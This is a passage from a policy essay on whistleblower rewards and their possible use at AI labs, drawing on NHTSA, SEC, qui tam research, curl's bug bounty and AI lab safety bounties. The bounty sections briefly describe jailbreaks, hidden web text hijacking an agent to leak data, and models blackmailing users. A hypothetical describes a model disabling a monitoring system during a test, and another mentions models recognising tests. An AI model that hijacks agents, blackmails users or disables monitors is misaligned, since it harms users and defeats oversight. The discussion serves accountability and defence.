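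| Part of the penalty | Hyundai | Kia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid to the government in January 2021 | $54 million | $27 million | $81 million |
| For the company to spend on safety improvements | $40 million | $16 million | $56 million |
| Payable only after further violations | $46 million | $27 million | $73 million |
| Total | $140 million | $70 million | $210 million |

On 5 November 2021 NHTSA awarded Kim $24.3 million, which was 30 per cent of the cash collected but about 12 per cent of the full penalty. Kim had asked for $41.1 million, a figure that counted the money set aside for safety improvements, plus a share of the deferred penalties if they came due. NHTSA said it could pay only from money the government had collected. A lab employee could face the same problem. If a regulator makes a lab spend its penalty on better testing, that may do more for safety but leaves less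 for the person who reported it.

Kim had left Hyundai by the time of the award. NHTSA did not say in its decision why he left or whether the company retaliated. It said that nothing disqualified him, but did not explain how he met the internal reporting condition. Raising concerns with colleagues may have been enough, or NHTSA may have accepted that Hyundai already knew, since some of the information came from the company's own quality team. Or Hyundai may have lacked a mechanism that protected employees from retaliation, in which case the condition did not apply. This last explanation is plausible because the settlement required Hyundai to review its internal reporting programme, allow anonymous reports and guarantee that reporters would not suffer retaliation, but those requirements are far from proof.

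### One award in ten years

Congress gave NHTSA 18 months, until June 2017, to write its rules. The agency published a draft in April 2023 and the final version in December 2024, seven and a half years late. It could pay awards in the meantime, as it did in Kim's case. Kim's award came five years and three months after the first visit, and ten months after the companies had paid. NHTSA has no dedicated whistleblower office, and it declined to set a deadline for deciding claims. In March 2026 its *Whistleblower Program* page still listed only one award.

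NHTSA had received about 300 potential whistleblower reports, counted broadly to include phone calls and letters, by the time it published the final rule. Only one led to an award, probably mainly because few cases produce a large enough penalty, rather than because of the internal reporting condition. In some years NHTSA collected no penalty above $1 million, and it expects only one or two qualifying cases a year. An AI programme could also have few qualifying cases, since it would cover only a handful of companies.

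Kim's case shows that an employee can report to the company first and still win the maximum percentage. It doesn't show that the condition made any difference, because Kim might have gone to the company anyway, as most SEC award winners did without being required to. It also doesn't show how many people kept quiet because they were afraid to report internally, which was the SEC's main worry about such a condition. Finding that out would require knowing how many of the 300 told their employers first and, harder still, how many people never contacted NHTSA.

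Better evidence on the first point may come from NHTSA's new reporting form, on which employees state whether their company has an internal reporting mechanism, whether they used it and, if not, why not. The agency expects about 50 forms a year. After five years it would have about 250 answers, enough to estimate the share who reported internally to within about six percentage points. The answers would cover everyone who filed a form, not only award winners, but they would be somewhat unreliable because people hoping for an award have a reason to say they told their employer.

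### How the condition would work at an AI lab

Suppose Congress applied the same condition and exceptions to AI labs, and a researcher who knows about a skipped safety test fears she would be dismissed for reporting it internally. Her fear would have to be reasonable. It would help her case if the lab had recently dismissed someone who raised a similar concern, as critics allege OpenAI has done, but a general feeling that managers dislike criticism might not be enough. The lab could not defeat her claim just by pointing to a confidential hotline. Ford asked NHTSA to presume that such a hotline protects people from retaliation, and NHTSA refused because the details of a report can reveal who made it. If only six people at the lab had worked on the test, the details of her report would very likely identify her.

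She would still be taking a risk, because the regulator might later decide that her fear was unreasonable. Suppose the award is $3 million and the chance of a sanction is 25 per cent, as in the earlier example, and she is 80 per cent confident that the regulator will accept her reasons. Skipping the internal report would cost her an average of $150,000 (20 per cent × 25 per cent × $3 million). Retaliation would cost her about $1.1 million, or two years' pay. Reporting internally would therefore be worse for her financially if it raised her chance of retaliation by more than about 13 percentage points. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that the condition would mostly affect people who are only slightly worried, and would do little to make those who seriously expect to be dismissed report internally.

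Now suppose that her manager ordered the team to skip the test. The lab arguably knows already, so she could go straight to the regulator. But it isn't clear whose knowledge counts as the lab's. The manager may know while the board and the compliance office, who could fix the problem, do not. The vehicle statute refers only to what the manufacturer knows, and NHTSA has left the question to be settled case by case. An AI law could limit the exception to cases where the board or a safety committee knew.

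The internal-reporting condition would clearly apply to a researcher who discovers through her own analysis that a model has a dangerous capability, if the lab has a trustworthy hotline and she has no particular reason to fear using it. Nobody else knows about the capability, so the lab can't act unless she reports it. She also has little to lose financially, because the lab has probably not yet committed an offence that could earn her an award. If the lab ignores her and releases the model in breach of its legal duties, she will already have met the condition.

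In the cases most likely to produce an award, managers will often already know about the problem. NHTSA penalises late recalls because a company failed to act promptly on a defect that it knew about or should have known about. Similarly, a lab that lies about its test results or abandons its published safety framework has probably done so with some manager's approval. Nobody has measured how often the exceptions would apply at AI labs, but suppose, for illustration, that 100 employees at labs with a suitable hotline have information that could lead to a sanction. If managers already know in 70 cases, and 10 of the other 30 employees reasonably fear retaliation, 20 would have to report internally first. If managers know in only 40 cases, and 10 of the other 60 employees reasonably fear retaliation, 50 would have to.

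The exception for information the company already has accounts for most of the difference. Employers who wanted to hear more reports first would have to persuade legislators to narrow it. If legislators removed it, an employee with no reason to fear retaliation might have to alert the managers who ordered the violation, giving them a chance to destroy the evidence.

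## Low-quality tips at the SEC and weak lawsuits under the False Claims Act

NHTSA received about 300 reports in the nine years between the vehicle safety law and its final rule. The SEC received about 27,000 whistleblower tips in fiscal 2025 alone and paid 48 people. These numbers can't establish that money attracts low-quality tips.

### What makes a report poor

People use the word "frivolous" for at least four different things. In the case of a lab that may have skipped a safety test, they would look like this:

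- **A false report.** An employee who knows the lab ran the test tells the regulator that it didn't.
- **An honest mistake.** An employee can't find the results and reports a skipped test, when in fact another team ran it.
- **A true but trivial report.** The lab ran the test and published the results two days late.
- **A meritless claim for an award.** The regulator fines the lab for skipping the test, and an employee who had only ever complained about expense accounts applies for a share.

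Deliberately false reports and honest mistakes can both put an innocent lab under investigation, but punishing liars deters only the deliberate falsehoods. Trivial reports mostly waste staff time. People file meritless award claims after the regulator has won its case, so those claims can't harm an innocent company, though they can delay payment to people who deserve it.

A self-interested report may still be sound. An employee who resents a missed promotion and wants $3 million may be right about whether a safety test took place. Investigators have reason to check such a report for exaggeration, but they can establish whether the test took place without knowing the employee's motive.

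### Two people and 12,000 tips

The SEC attributes about 12,000 of its fiscal 2025 tips to two people, an average of roughly 16 a day each. The same two sent more than 14,000 in fiscal 2024 and nearly 7,000 in fiscal 2023, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024). Excluding their tips changes the annual totals considerably.

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
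| All whistleblower tips | about 24,980 | about 27,000 |
| Tips from the two heavy filers | over 14,000 | about 12,000 |
| Tips from everyone else | about 11,000 | about 15,000 |
| People awarded | 47 | 48 |
| People awarded per 1,000 tips | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| The same, without the heavy filers' tips | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Claimants barred for frivolous award claims | 1 | 5 |

The law firm Arnold & Porter (2024) noted that total tips to the SEC rose from 12,322 in fiscal 2022 to 18,354 in 2023 and 24,980 in 2024, and questioned whether the last figure was really a record. Carlton Fields calculated that, excluding two heavy filers, the SEC received about 11,000 tips in both 2023 and 2024, so those two accounted for essentially all of the growth in 2024. In fiscal 2025, the two heavy filers sent fewer tips and everyone else sent over a third more.

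Dividing the number of awards by the number of tips does not show what share of tips were accurate. Most of the people the SEC paid in 2025 had sent their tips years earlier, when the total number of tips was different. An accurate tip earns nothing if the sanction is $1 million or less, if staff already had the information, or if they lack the time to pursue it. If ten people truthfully report the same fraud, only the first report may be useful. Some people who send tips never apply for an award.

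The approval rate for award claims is also a poor measure of accuracy. Sadoudi (2026) calculated in *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* that the SEC granted about 15.6 per cent of the claims it decided in 2025, down from 34.5 per cent in 2024. A change in applicants' honesty is unlikely to explain such a large drop in one year. The SEC says it often denies a claim because investigators never received or used the tip, which may still have been true.

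The SEC's award figures also depend on the period measured. *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* (Whistleblower Network News) reports that the agency rejected all 24 claims it decided in the first three months of fiscal 2026. By the end of that fiscal year, it had made 65 awards worth more than $158 million, according to its annual report, published on 16 November (Smoak, 2026, *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*).

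The number of cases an agency can bring also limits how many tips it can reward. The SEC (2026) filed 348 enforcement actions in fiscal 2026. If it received as many tips as in 2025, almost 99 per cent of them led to no action, even if every action came from a different tip.

The annual reports for 2024 and 2025 don't give the share of tips that staff judged credible or the hours they spent on the rest. According to the reports, a separate Office of Market Intelligence, whose staff include lawyers, accountants and market specialists, reads the tips, while the whistleblower office mainly handles award claims. The Office of Market Intelligence would be busy even without a bounty, since about 20,000 of the 45,130 tips, complaints and referrals the SEC received in fiscal 2024 came from outside the whistleblower programme. Excluding tips from the two heavy filers, whistleblower tips made up only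 about a third of the total.

The heavy filers almost certainly were not insiders at thousands of companies. The SEC takes tips from anyone, including investors, competitors and people who analyse public data, and 38 per cent of the people it paid in fiscal 2024 were outsiders. An AI programme that paid only lab employees and contractors would exclude most speculative filers, but would also lose some good outside analysis.

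### Which filters stop a tip and which stop only a payment

The SEC's rules contain five filters, but most of them come into play long after someone has had to read the tip.

| Filter | What it does to a weak tip | What it does to payment |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration under penalty of perjury | Deters deliberate lies by people who want an award, but not honest mistakes | A person who knowingly lies loses any award |
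| Original information | Staff must still read the tip to see whether it is new | Blocks awards for recycled news |
| Sanctions above $1 million | Nothing directly | Blocks awards for small violations, including real ones |
| Payment only on success | Discourages tips that take a lot of work | Blocks awards unless the tip helped produce a sanction |
| Bar for repeated frivolous claims | Very little | Can permanently end a person's eligibility |

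Payment only on success sounds like a strong filter, but it is weak against tips that cost almost nothing to send. The average award in fiscal 2025 was about $1.25 million. If a tip takes an hour to write and has a one in 2,000 chance of earning that much, the hour is worth about $600. (AI tools have since made the writing cheaper still.)

The SEC can bar someone who makes three or more award claims that are frivolous or have no plausible connection to the case. Tips don't count toward the three, so a person could send 6,000 tips a year without breaking this rule, as long as they never applied for an award. An AI regulator worried about its workload would need an earlier check, such as a limit on the number of open tips per person.

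Apart from any formal rules, employees also have a financial reason not to report on weak evidence, because accusing an employer is costly whether or not the accusation is right. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, compared people who had filed qui tam suits with similar colleagues at the same firms. The whistleblowers' incomes were 7 to 9 per cent lower one, five and ten years later. The estimate is rough, since it uses the median income of the neighbourhood where each person lived. For an engineer earning $557,000, a loss of 8.6 per cent would be about $48,000 a year.

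The Justice Department weakened one of the usual filters in October 2026, when it announced a Fraud Whistleblower Incentive Program that pays an up-front award for tips that lead to criminal charges (Justice Department, 2026). This spares reporters a wait of years, but the department could pay for a tip and then lose the case.

Qui tam suits face earlier filters. A court can throw out a suit that copies an earlier one, repeats public information or concerns a matter the government is already pursuing. The Justice Department can also ask for dismissal. In a January 2018 memo reported by Legal Newsline, Michael Granston, who ran the department's civil fraud section, told its lawyers to consider doing so when a suit was "meritless" or "parasitic". He worried that weak suits could produce rulings that hampered the government in good ones.

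### Whether larger rewards brought weaker lawsuits

Weak qui tam suits are common. Dey and colleagues report that fewer than 30 per cent end in a settlement, and they infer that most of the others lacked merit or strong enough evidence. The harder question is whether money makes the problem worse. They tested this with 5,138 suits that whistleblowers filed between 1994 and 2012, using three appeals court rulings that each made suing more lucrative in one part of the country:

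- In 1994 the court in San Francisco held that the Justice Department could influence a settlement only if it had joined the suit, which gave whistleblowers more room to bargain.
- In 2002 the court in St Louis held that damages could exceed the amount in the original complaint.
- In 2007 the court in Chicago allowed penalties far larger than the damages.

Each ruling bound only the district courts in its region. The researchers measured how suits changed in those districts after the ruling and subtracted the change in other districts. If suits rose from 100 to 115 in the affected districts and from 100 to 108 in the others, they would attribute the extra seven to the ruling.

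Affected districts received 6.9 per cent more suits. Investigations became 36.5 per cent longer, which adds about five months to the average of 409 days. The share of suits that the Justice Department joined rose by 3.2 per cent, and the share that settled rose by 3 per cent. If the extra suits had been meritless, the department would be expected to dismiss them quickly, and average quality would be expected to fall. The researchers concluded that larger rewards did not mainly attract meritless suits.

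They also found that filings in other courts did not fall, which suggests that whistleblowers had not simply moved their suits to the more generous courts. The effects were significantly smaller for suits that the department had brought itself, without a whistleblower, so they are unlikely to be explained entirely by the department working harder in the affected districts.

This is the best available evidence on whether bigger rewards reduce quality, but it has weaknesses. The data begin in 1994, the year of the San Francisco ruling, so they include little or nothing from before the ruling for the western districts. The comparison there depends heavily on what happened after 2001, when the same court made suing less attractive again. Only three of twelve regions had a relevant ruling, so the results could be a coincidence.

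A rise in settlements also doesn't necessarily mean that the suits improved. A company that faces a much larger possible penalty has more reason to settle even if it is innocent, and the researchers point out that the 1994 ruling might have led the Justice Department to join more suits to police collusive deals. The result also concerns a larger bounty for people who could already earn one, whereas employees of AI labs would go from no bounty to a large one.

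The same study found no fall in the share of employee suits that began with an internal complaint, and its margin of error rules out a drop of more than about 1.5 percentage points. This is stronger evidence about whether employees bypass their employers than the counts of award winners, because the study measures the effect of a change in the size of the reward. It does not cover people who complained internally and never sued.

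It also suggests that the National Whistleblowers Center's figure of 89.7 per cent was too high. Of the 1,666 employees in the suits with court documents, 897 (54 per cent) clearly described an internal complaint, though some of the others may have complained without saying so. Suits that began without an internal complaint were, if anything, slightly more likely to settle (about 30 per cent did, against 25 per cent of the rest), so going straight to the government did not indicate a weak case.

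### Lawyers as filters

Federal courts generally don't let people bring qui tam suits without a lawyer. The SEC requires a lawyer only for anonymous tips, and the lawyer must certify that they reviewed the form for completeness and accuracy. Whistleblowers' lawyers usually work for a share of the award, so they lose money on cases that fail.

Whistleblowers' lawyers have a strong financial reason to be choosy, and a firm that accepted every client would probably not last long. Dey and colleagues put the average expected reward from a qui tam suit at about $140,000, based on an 18.5 per cent chance of a settlement, an average settlement of $3.8 million and a 20 per cent share for the whistleblower. A lawyer who took 40 per cent of that would expect $56,000, and successful whistleblowers wait four years on average for their money.

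In *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex* (2023), the law professor Alexander Platt argues that the SEC and CFTC have in effect handed much of the screening of tips to private lawyers, who answer to nobody for how they do it. Lawyers pick tips that are likely to pay, which may not be the ones that matter most to the public. Platt also worries that lawyers who regularly deal with the agencies, some of them former officials, have an advantage over other lawyers. If so, whether staff take a tip seriously may depend partly on which lawyer submits it.

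Platt's criticism would apply with more force to AI. A lawyer paid from sanctions would gladly take a report that a rich lab had clearly lied to investors, but would have no financial reason to take one about a frightening but lawful capability, or about a serious breach by a start-up that could not pay a large fine. Nobody outside the law firm would know about the refusal. An AI programme that counted on lawyers to reduce its workload would therefore need to let employees without a lawyer report to it directly.

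### When a false report does harm

A regulator could receive a great many false reports without punishing a single innocent company. Yehonatan Givati's *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (2016) treats false reports as a problem for deterrence when they succeed. The reasoning is easiest to follow in a simplified form. Let *g* be the chance that a company that breaks the rules ends up paying a fine, *n* the chance that an innocent company does, and *F* the fine. The company gains *b* by breaking the rules. In money terms it will obey if

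*b* < (*g* − *n*) × *F*.

For a given fine, deterrence depends only on the gap between the chance that a guilty lab pays (*g*) and the chance that an innocent one does (*n*). Suppose the fine is $30 million, *g* is 40 per cent and *n* is 5 per cent. Obeying the rules then saves a lab $10.5 million on average. If a larger bounty raises *g* to 50 per cent and *n* to 20 per cent, the regulator catches more offenders, but the saving falls to $9 million. A lab that could gain $10 million by skipping a test would now skip it. False reports that investigators reject do not change *n*.

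Rejected reports still cause problems that this version of the model omits. Staff have to read them, the accused company has to hire lawyers, and a true warning may wait behind them. For a small AI office that needs to act before a company releases an AI model, the delay could be the most serious problem.

The accuracy of reports also depends on how common violations are, which can make a good programme look bad. Suppose labs must run 1,000 safety tests, and employees report 80 per cent of skipped tests but also wrongly report 5 per cent of properly run ones. If labs skip 200 tests, the regulator receives 160 true reports and 40 mistaken ones, so 80 per cent are accurate. If labs skip only 10, it receives 8 true reports and about 50 mistaken ones, so 14 per cent are accurate. Employees are equally careful in both cases, so if the bounty persuaded labs to stop skipping tests, it also caused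 the drop in accuracy.

How much this matters depends on how accurate the investigators are. If they uphold 90 per cent of the true reports and 5 per cent of the mistaken ones, about 7 of the 10 skipped tests lead to a fine, and so do 2 or 3 of the 990 that labs ran properly. That level of accuracy is plausible when investigators have to decide whether a test took place, since they can usually settle that from computer logs. It is less plausible when they have to decide whether a safeguard was good enough, since even a lab's own experts may disagree about that. If investigators upheld 40 per cent of the mistaken reports, they would fine labs for about 20 properly run tests and 7 skipped ones. The chance of a wrongful fine would still be only 2 per cent per test, so skipping one would remain a bad bet. But a lab that ran 100 tests properly could expect two fines, and if the law held labs only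 to the tests they had promised, they would have a good reason to promise fewer.

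## Software bug bounties and AI-written reports

Bug bounties show what can happen when an organisation offers money for technical claims that take little effort to write and a lot to check. Most people who claim these bounties are outsiders, who don't risk a job by reporting and usually know less about the product than employees do. A bounty open only to lab employees should therefore attract a smaller share of poor claims than bug bounties do.

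### The flood of reports at curl

The open-source program curl transfers data over the internet and runs on billions of phones, cars and servers. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, is the only member of its small security team who works on it full time. In April 2019 the project began offering money for reports of security flaws. By 2024 it offered about $500 for a minor flaw and almost $5,000 for a serious one.

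In the first five and a half years of its bounty, curl received 477 reports. About 15 per cent described real vulnerabilities, 19 per cent described ordinary bugs and 65 per cent described no bug. Stenberg still considered the bounty a great success, because the team could dismiss most of the bad reports within minutes.

AI models then made it easy to write long, convincing reports of flaws that did not exist. In 2025 the share of reports the team confirmed fell below 5 per cent. Three or four people spent between half an hour and three hours each on every report. If three people spend an hour each on every report, the team spends about 20 hours per real vulnerability when 15 per cent of reports are right, and 60 hours when 5 per cent are.

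The curl project ended its bounty on 31 January 2026, after paying researchers more than $100,000 and confirming 87 vulnerabilities. Its maintainers blamed "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith", in a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*.

Reports dropped at first, but they began to climb in March and soon reached about double the 2025 rate, although curl still paid nothing. This time most of them were good. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that curl confirmed 15 to 16 per cent of reports and that almost every report now involved AI. Maintainers of Firefox, Python, the Linux kernel and many other projects told him they saw the same trend. By November curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, according to *curl on OSS-Scanner*, nearly as many as in almost seven years of paying for them.

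### How much of this the money explains

Reports improved after curl ended its bounty, but this doesn't show that money had caused the bad ones. The project also switched reporting platforms in February and switched back in March, and AI tools were improving quickly. When someone asked what curl had changed to get better reports, Stenberg, who posts as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

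Money alone can't explain the collapse either, because curl had paid bounties for five years without one. According to figures from HackerOne, which hosted the programme, reports to other open-source projects with bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, stayed flat or fell slightly while curl's rose sharply.

Obvious AI fabrications also made up only about 20 per cent of curl's reports in the first half of 2025. If the other 80 per cent had been as accurate as in earlier years, the team would have confirmed about 12 per cent of all reports, but it confirmed about 5 per cent. Stenberg suspected that AI had misled many of the other reporters too, in ways that were harder to spot.

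The most likely explanation is that the bounty gave people a reason to try their luck, and AI removed most of the effort that had put them off. But more people than ever sent reports after the bounty ended, so refusing to pay might not protect an AI regulator from a flood of reports. Some reporters want credit, practice or a job. Patrick Levermore's 2023 study of AI safety bounties for the think tank Rethink Priorities cites surveys in which HackerOne's users ranked learning new skills above money. Fewer than 1 per cent of HackerOne's registered accounts had ever earned a cash reward.

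Unpaid reports can also be excellent. An Anthropic employee using the company's new code scanner reported the most serious flaw that curl disclosed in 2026, months after the bounty had ended. This is some evidence that people with valuable information will share it without being paid, though an employee whose job includes finding flaws in other people's software is in a very different position from one who accuses their own employer.

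Accurate reports also exhausted maintainers, because someone has to fix each flaw and write a public notice about it. By the middle of 2026 curl was receiving more than one report a day, and its maintainers refused to accept any during July. Stenberg called this "possibly our best project decision in a long while" and knew of no resulting attack, but thought it too early to be sure. The risk was tolerable because curl's flaws are rarely severe. An office that receives warnings about AI models days before their release could hardly close for a month. A successful bounty might well produce many accurate reports, and the office would need enough staff to handle them.

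AI-generated reports have also strained larger organisations. GitHub, which hosts software projects, split its bounty into a public and a private scheme after receiving a large number of them, according to *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026).

### What AI labs pay outsiders to find

OpenAI opened a bounty for security flaws in April 2023. It excluded problems with its models' behaviour, which it said were not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", as quoted in The Record's *ChatGPT’s maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs*. By March 2026 it had rewarded 409 security flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*.

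That month OpenAI (2026) added a separate safety bounty for certain harms that are not ordinary security flaws. For example, hidden text on a web page might hijack a user's AI agent and make it leak private information. SecurityWeek reports a maximum reward of $7,500.

Other programmes pay for jailbreaks, which are prompts or techniques that make a model ignore its safety rules. A universal jailbreak works across many questions, not just one. OpenAI pays for a universal jailbreak that works on a fixed set of biosafety questions, and in 2026 it doubled the reward to $50,000. Anthropic pays for universal jailbreaks that get past filters it calls Constitutional Classifiers. Its top reward was $15,000 in its 2024 round. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced a top reward of $25,000 in 2025, which has since risen to $35,000. The $35,000 figure and the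 figures for Google come from *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum.

| Programme | What it pays for | Main limits | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty | Security flaws in products such as ChatGPT and Codex | Bonuses depend on the quality of the report and the reporter's record | $172,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI safety bounty | Hijacked agents, leaks of OpenAI's secrets, ways around account bans | Excludes jailbreaks; the flaw must be reproducible | $7,500 |
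| OpenAI bio bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biological risks | Private programme | $50,000 |
| Anthropic model safety bounty | Universal jailbreaks | Approved applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement | $35,000 |
| Google AI bounty | Harmful actions by AI products, data leaks, theft of models | Excludes jailbreaks that only produce forbidden content, and factual errors | $20,000 |

OpenAI raised its maximum bounty to $172,000 in November 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that the basic reward for an exceptional flaw stayed at $100,000, with bonuses making up the rest. But OpenAI sharply raised what it pays for less exceptional flaws, from medium to critical. Measured at the middle of each range, those rewards are now, on average, over four times what they were. OpenAI now multiplies the basic reward for a high-quality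 report, and it stressed the value of a reliable proof of concept, which demonstrates that the flaw can be exploited.

OpenAI and curl therefore responded in opposite ways to AI-written reports that take little effort to produce. OpenAI can afford staff to check them, and it pays bonuses to people who make the checking easier. Anthropic also moved towards payment when it closed its separate vulnerability disclosure programme in May 2026 and directed people to its bug bounty (Anthropic, 2026).

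The safety bounty has produced much less than the security one. When the Effective Altruism Forum essay appeared, OpenAI had rewarded six safety reports, and the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* suggests that OpenAI's products may be robust, that few people may know about the programme, or that the company may judge reports stingily. Outsiders can't tell which, because OpenAI doesn't explain what it has accepted and rejected. They also can't work out what share of the reports were sound without knowing how many were submitted.

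### Whether the labs should pay for more

Levermore thought safety bounties were worth trying. They might produce vivid examples of AI failures, which could persuade policymakers to act, and reveal talented testers whom labs could hire. Outsiders also have less reason than employees to be lenient with a company's product.

The best evidence available in 2023 was discouraging. In 2022, OpenAI ran a ChatGPT Feedback Contest that offered 20 prizes of $500 in credits for examples of problematic outputs, and it received 1,500 entries. A researcher told Rethink Priorities that none of them gave OpenAI's staff a valuable new insight, though they added examples of known problems. The researcher mostly blamed the contest's design and would in future ask each entrant for several examples of a single problem. That would make entering take more effort, and a set of related failures is more informative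 than an isolated one.

Levermore also saw dangers. A bounty that requires secrecy could pay people to keep quiet about findings they would otherwise have published, so the public would hear fewer warnings. Testers might discover methods that help criminals. And labs often can't repair a model as quickly as a software company can fix a bug, because the repair may require a new version of the model. Levermore expected the risks to grow with the models' abilities and recommended reviewing them every year.

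*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* argues that labs should go much further and pay for almost any flaw that could cause substantial harm, including jailbreaks that reveal dangerous information and attempts by a model to blackmail its user. Labs would also publish examples of accepted and rejected reports, as far as safety allows, so that researchers know what is worth their time. It also recommends that labs measure whether their bounties help at all, since the effect may be negligible.

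Part of the disagreement is about what a bounty is for. OpenAI accepts only problems that a clear set of steps can fix, and it told researchers that "we cannot reward requests for general product improvements", according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*. This rule makes sense for a company that wants repairs, and it keeps out vague complaints, but it would be a bad rule for reports to a regulator. Not knowing how to make a model safe is a reason to delay its release, and an employee who reveals the problem has done more good than one who finds an easy fix.

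### Rare failures and the 50 per cent rule

OpenAI's safety bounty accepts an attack that hijacks an agent only if it works at least half the time. This makes reports easy to check. An attack that works half the time has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, so if a reported attack fails all five, the claim is probably wrong.

The rule also screens out rare failures, some of which could be very serious. The Effective Altruism Forum essay points out that a terrorist group would need only one successful jailbreak. Suppose a prompt gets a model to give usable weapons instructions once in every 100 attempts. Someone who tries it 500 times has a better than 99 per cent chance of getting them. A checker who tries it five times has a 5 per cent chance of seeing the problem, and would need about 300 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance.

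Three hundred runs cost very little for a short prompt but could cost a great deal for an agent's task that takes several hours, so a bounty that accepted every claim of a rare failure would be expensive to operate. The dispute is narrower than this suggests, because the 50 per cent figure applies to hijacked agents, and *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* itself quotes OpenAI as accepting high-impact "partial or probabilistic exploits" if the researcher can show that they are not flukes.

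A better rule would require less reliability as the possible harm increased. Reporters would state how many times they tried and how often they succeeded, and the lab would run enough tests to check that rate. For a failure that occurred only once, the lab could look for the original session in its records.

Records matter even more for reports by employees. Suppose a researcher sees a model disable a monitoring system during an internal test, and the lab leaves the incident out of a safety report required by law. The regulator has to establish that the incident happened and that the lab omitted it, but doesn't have to reproduce the model's behavior. A reproducibility rule borrowed from bug bounties could therefore reject a true report of a serious violation.

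### When a claim needs judgement

A safety case is a lab's argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough to use. A researcher might report that her lab's safety case is inadequate because it relies on tests that the model can recognise as tests. Running code can't settle whether she is right, and experts may disagree, as they may about whether a safeguard is good enough.

Even in software, people can disagree about whether a flaw counts as a vulnerability. In December 2025 curl's maintainers fixed a bug in the way the program checked certain website names, but they thought it too unlikely to cause harm to be a vulnerability. The person who reported it disagreed and appealed to MITRE, an organisation that rules on disputes over the public list of known vulnerabilities. Both sides accepted that the bug was real, but the argument lasted about six months, until MITRE sided with curl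 on 24 June 2026.

AI-written reports may make such arguments more common. In November 2026, Anthropic's scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one recommended a change that would have created the flaw it described. So 41 reports identified something worth fixing, but most exaggerated its severity. The maintainers had also become stricter about what they called a vulnerability, partly to cope with their workload. Employees who use AI to draft reports about their labs could easily make the same mistake by describing a real gap in testing as an imminent catastrophe.

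Vague criteria also put off good reporters. People who had organised AI prizes told Levermore that established researchers are less willing to take part when the judges' decisions are subjective. Adam Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR AI, suggested to Rethink Priorities that researchers first describe the type of problem they hope to demonstrate and that the organiser then agree a reward for succeeding. An AI regulator could adapt this by letting an employee's lawyer describe a concern in general terms and learn whether it would qualify before the employee takes the risk of reporting it.

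A regulator could also separate the parts of a claim that it can check from those that need judgement. For example, a lab might state in its safety case that it tested the final version of the model when, according to its logs, it tested an earlier one. Investigators can check for this discrepancy quickly. If they find it, they have good reason to ask independent experts about the rest of the claim. If every checkable part is false, they can give the report a low priority without deciding whether the safety case was adequate.

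The judge should also be independent. In a bug bounty, the company usually decides whether to pay for a report about its own product. That works well enough when the flaw is easy to demonstrate and cheap to fix. A lab asked to pay for criticism of its own safety case would have a strong reason to find it unconvincing.

### Screening methods that would suit employees' reports

Demanding specific evidence at the start is the most useful method to borrow. Stenberg asks people who report flaws to begin with a short explanation in their own words and to include code that demonstrates the problem. A regulator could similarly ask employees to state which commitment the lab broke, when, and which records would prove it. An insider could do this in a few minutes, but an outsider relying on AI would have to invent details that the lab's records could disprove. The regulator should not insist on copies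 of the records, because copying them could expose the employee or spread dangerous information.

Paying extra for well-documented reports would also work for AI safety bounties. It still lets an employee who has seen only part of a problem report it, which a ban on weak reports would not.

Vetting would be simpler than in bug bounties. OpenAI and Anthropic have to guess from applicants' past work who might find a jailbreak, which can exclude capable newcomers. A regulator would only have to confirm that someone works or has worked at a lab, and a lawyer could do that without revealing the person's name. This check alone should keep out people like the SEC's two heavy filers.

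Reputation scores would be much less useful. HackerOne lowers a user's score after a bad report, but Stenberg found that this hardly deterred newcomers, who could open another account. Most employees will report their lab at most once, so they would have no score when they do.

Some people urged curl to charge a fee for each report and refund it if the report was sound. Stenberg rejected the idea because it would be awkward to administer and would discourage some legitimate reports. A fee would suit lab employees even less, since they already risk their careers by reporting.

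*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* suggests using language models to grade submissions. The models could also group duplicates and flag reports that name no date or document. Letting them reject reports would be riskier. People would soon learn to write the kind of report the model accepts, and it could then reject an employee's true but clumsily written warning while accepting a polished false one.

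## Britain's rejection of rewards and the experiments on motive

In July 2014, Britain's main financial regulators gave fear of poor reports as one reason for refusing to pay whistleblowers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) polices how financial firms behave, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. When the FCA was new, its head, Martin Wheatley, had been "absolutely interested" in exploring cash incentives, according to Pinsent Masons' *MPs back stronger protections for UK whistleblowers*.

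In autumn 2013 staff from the FCA and the PRA visited the SEC, the CFTC and the US Justice Department, and met lawyers for whistleblowers and for the companies they accuse. The FCA also lent an employee to the SEC to study its programme. In *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers* (2014), the two regulators told a parliamentary committee that rewards were unlikely to bring in more reports or better ones. They proposed instead to make a senior manager at each firm answerable for its internal channels. The British Bankers' Association and the whistleblowers' organisations they consulted also opposed rewards.

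They also pointed out that fewer than 1 per cent of the whistleblowing cases they received led to a fine. In most cases, supervisors corrected the problem without one. The FCA expected about 1,200 cases in 2014, so at that rate awards based on fines would have gone to fewer than a dozen people.

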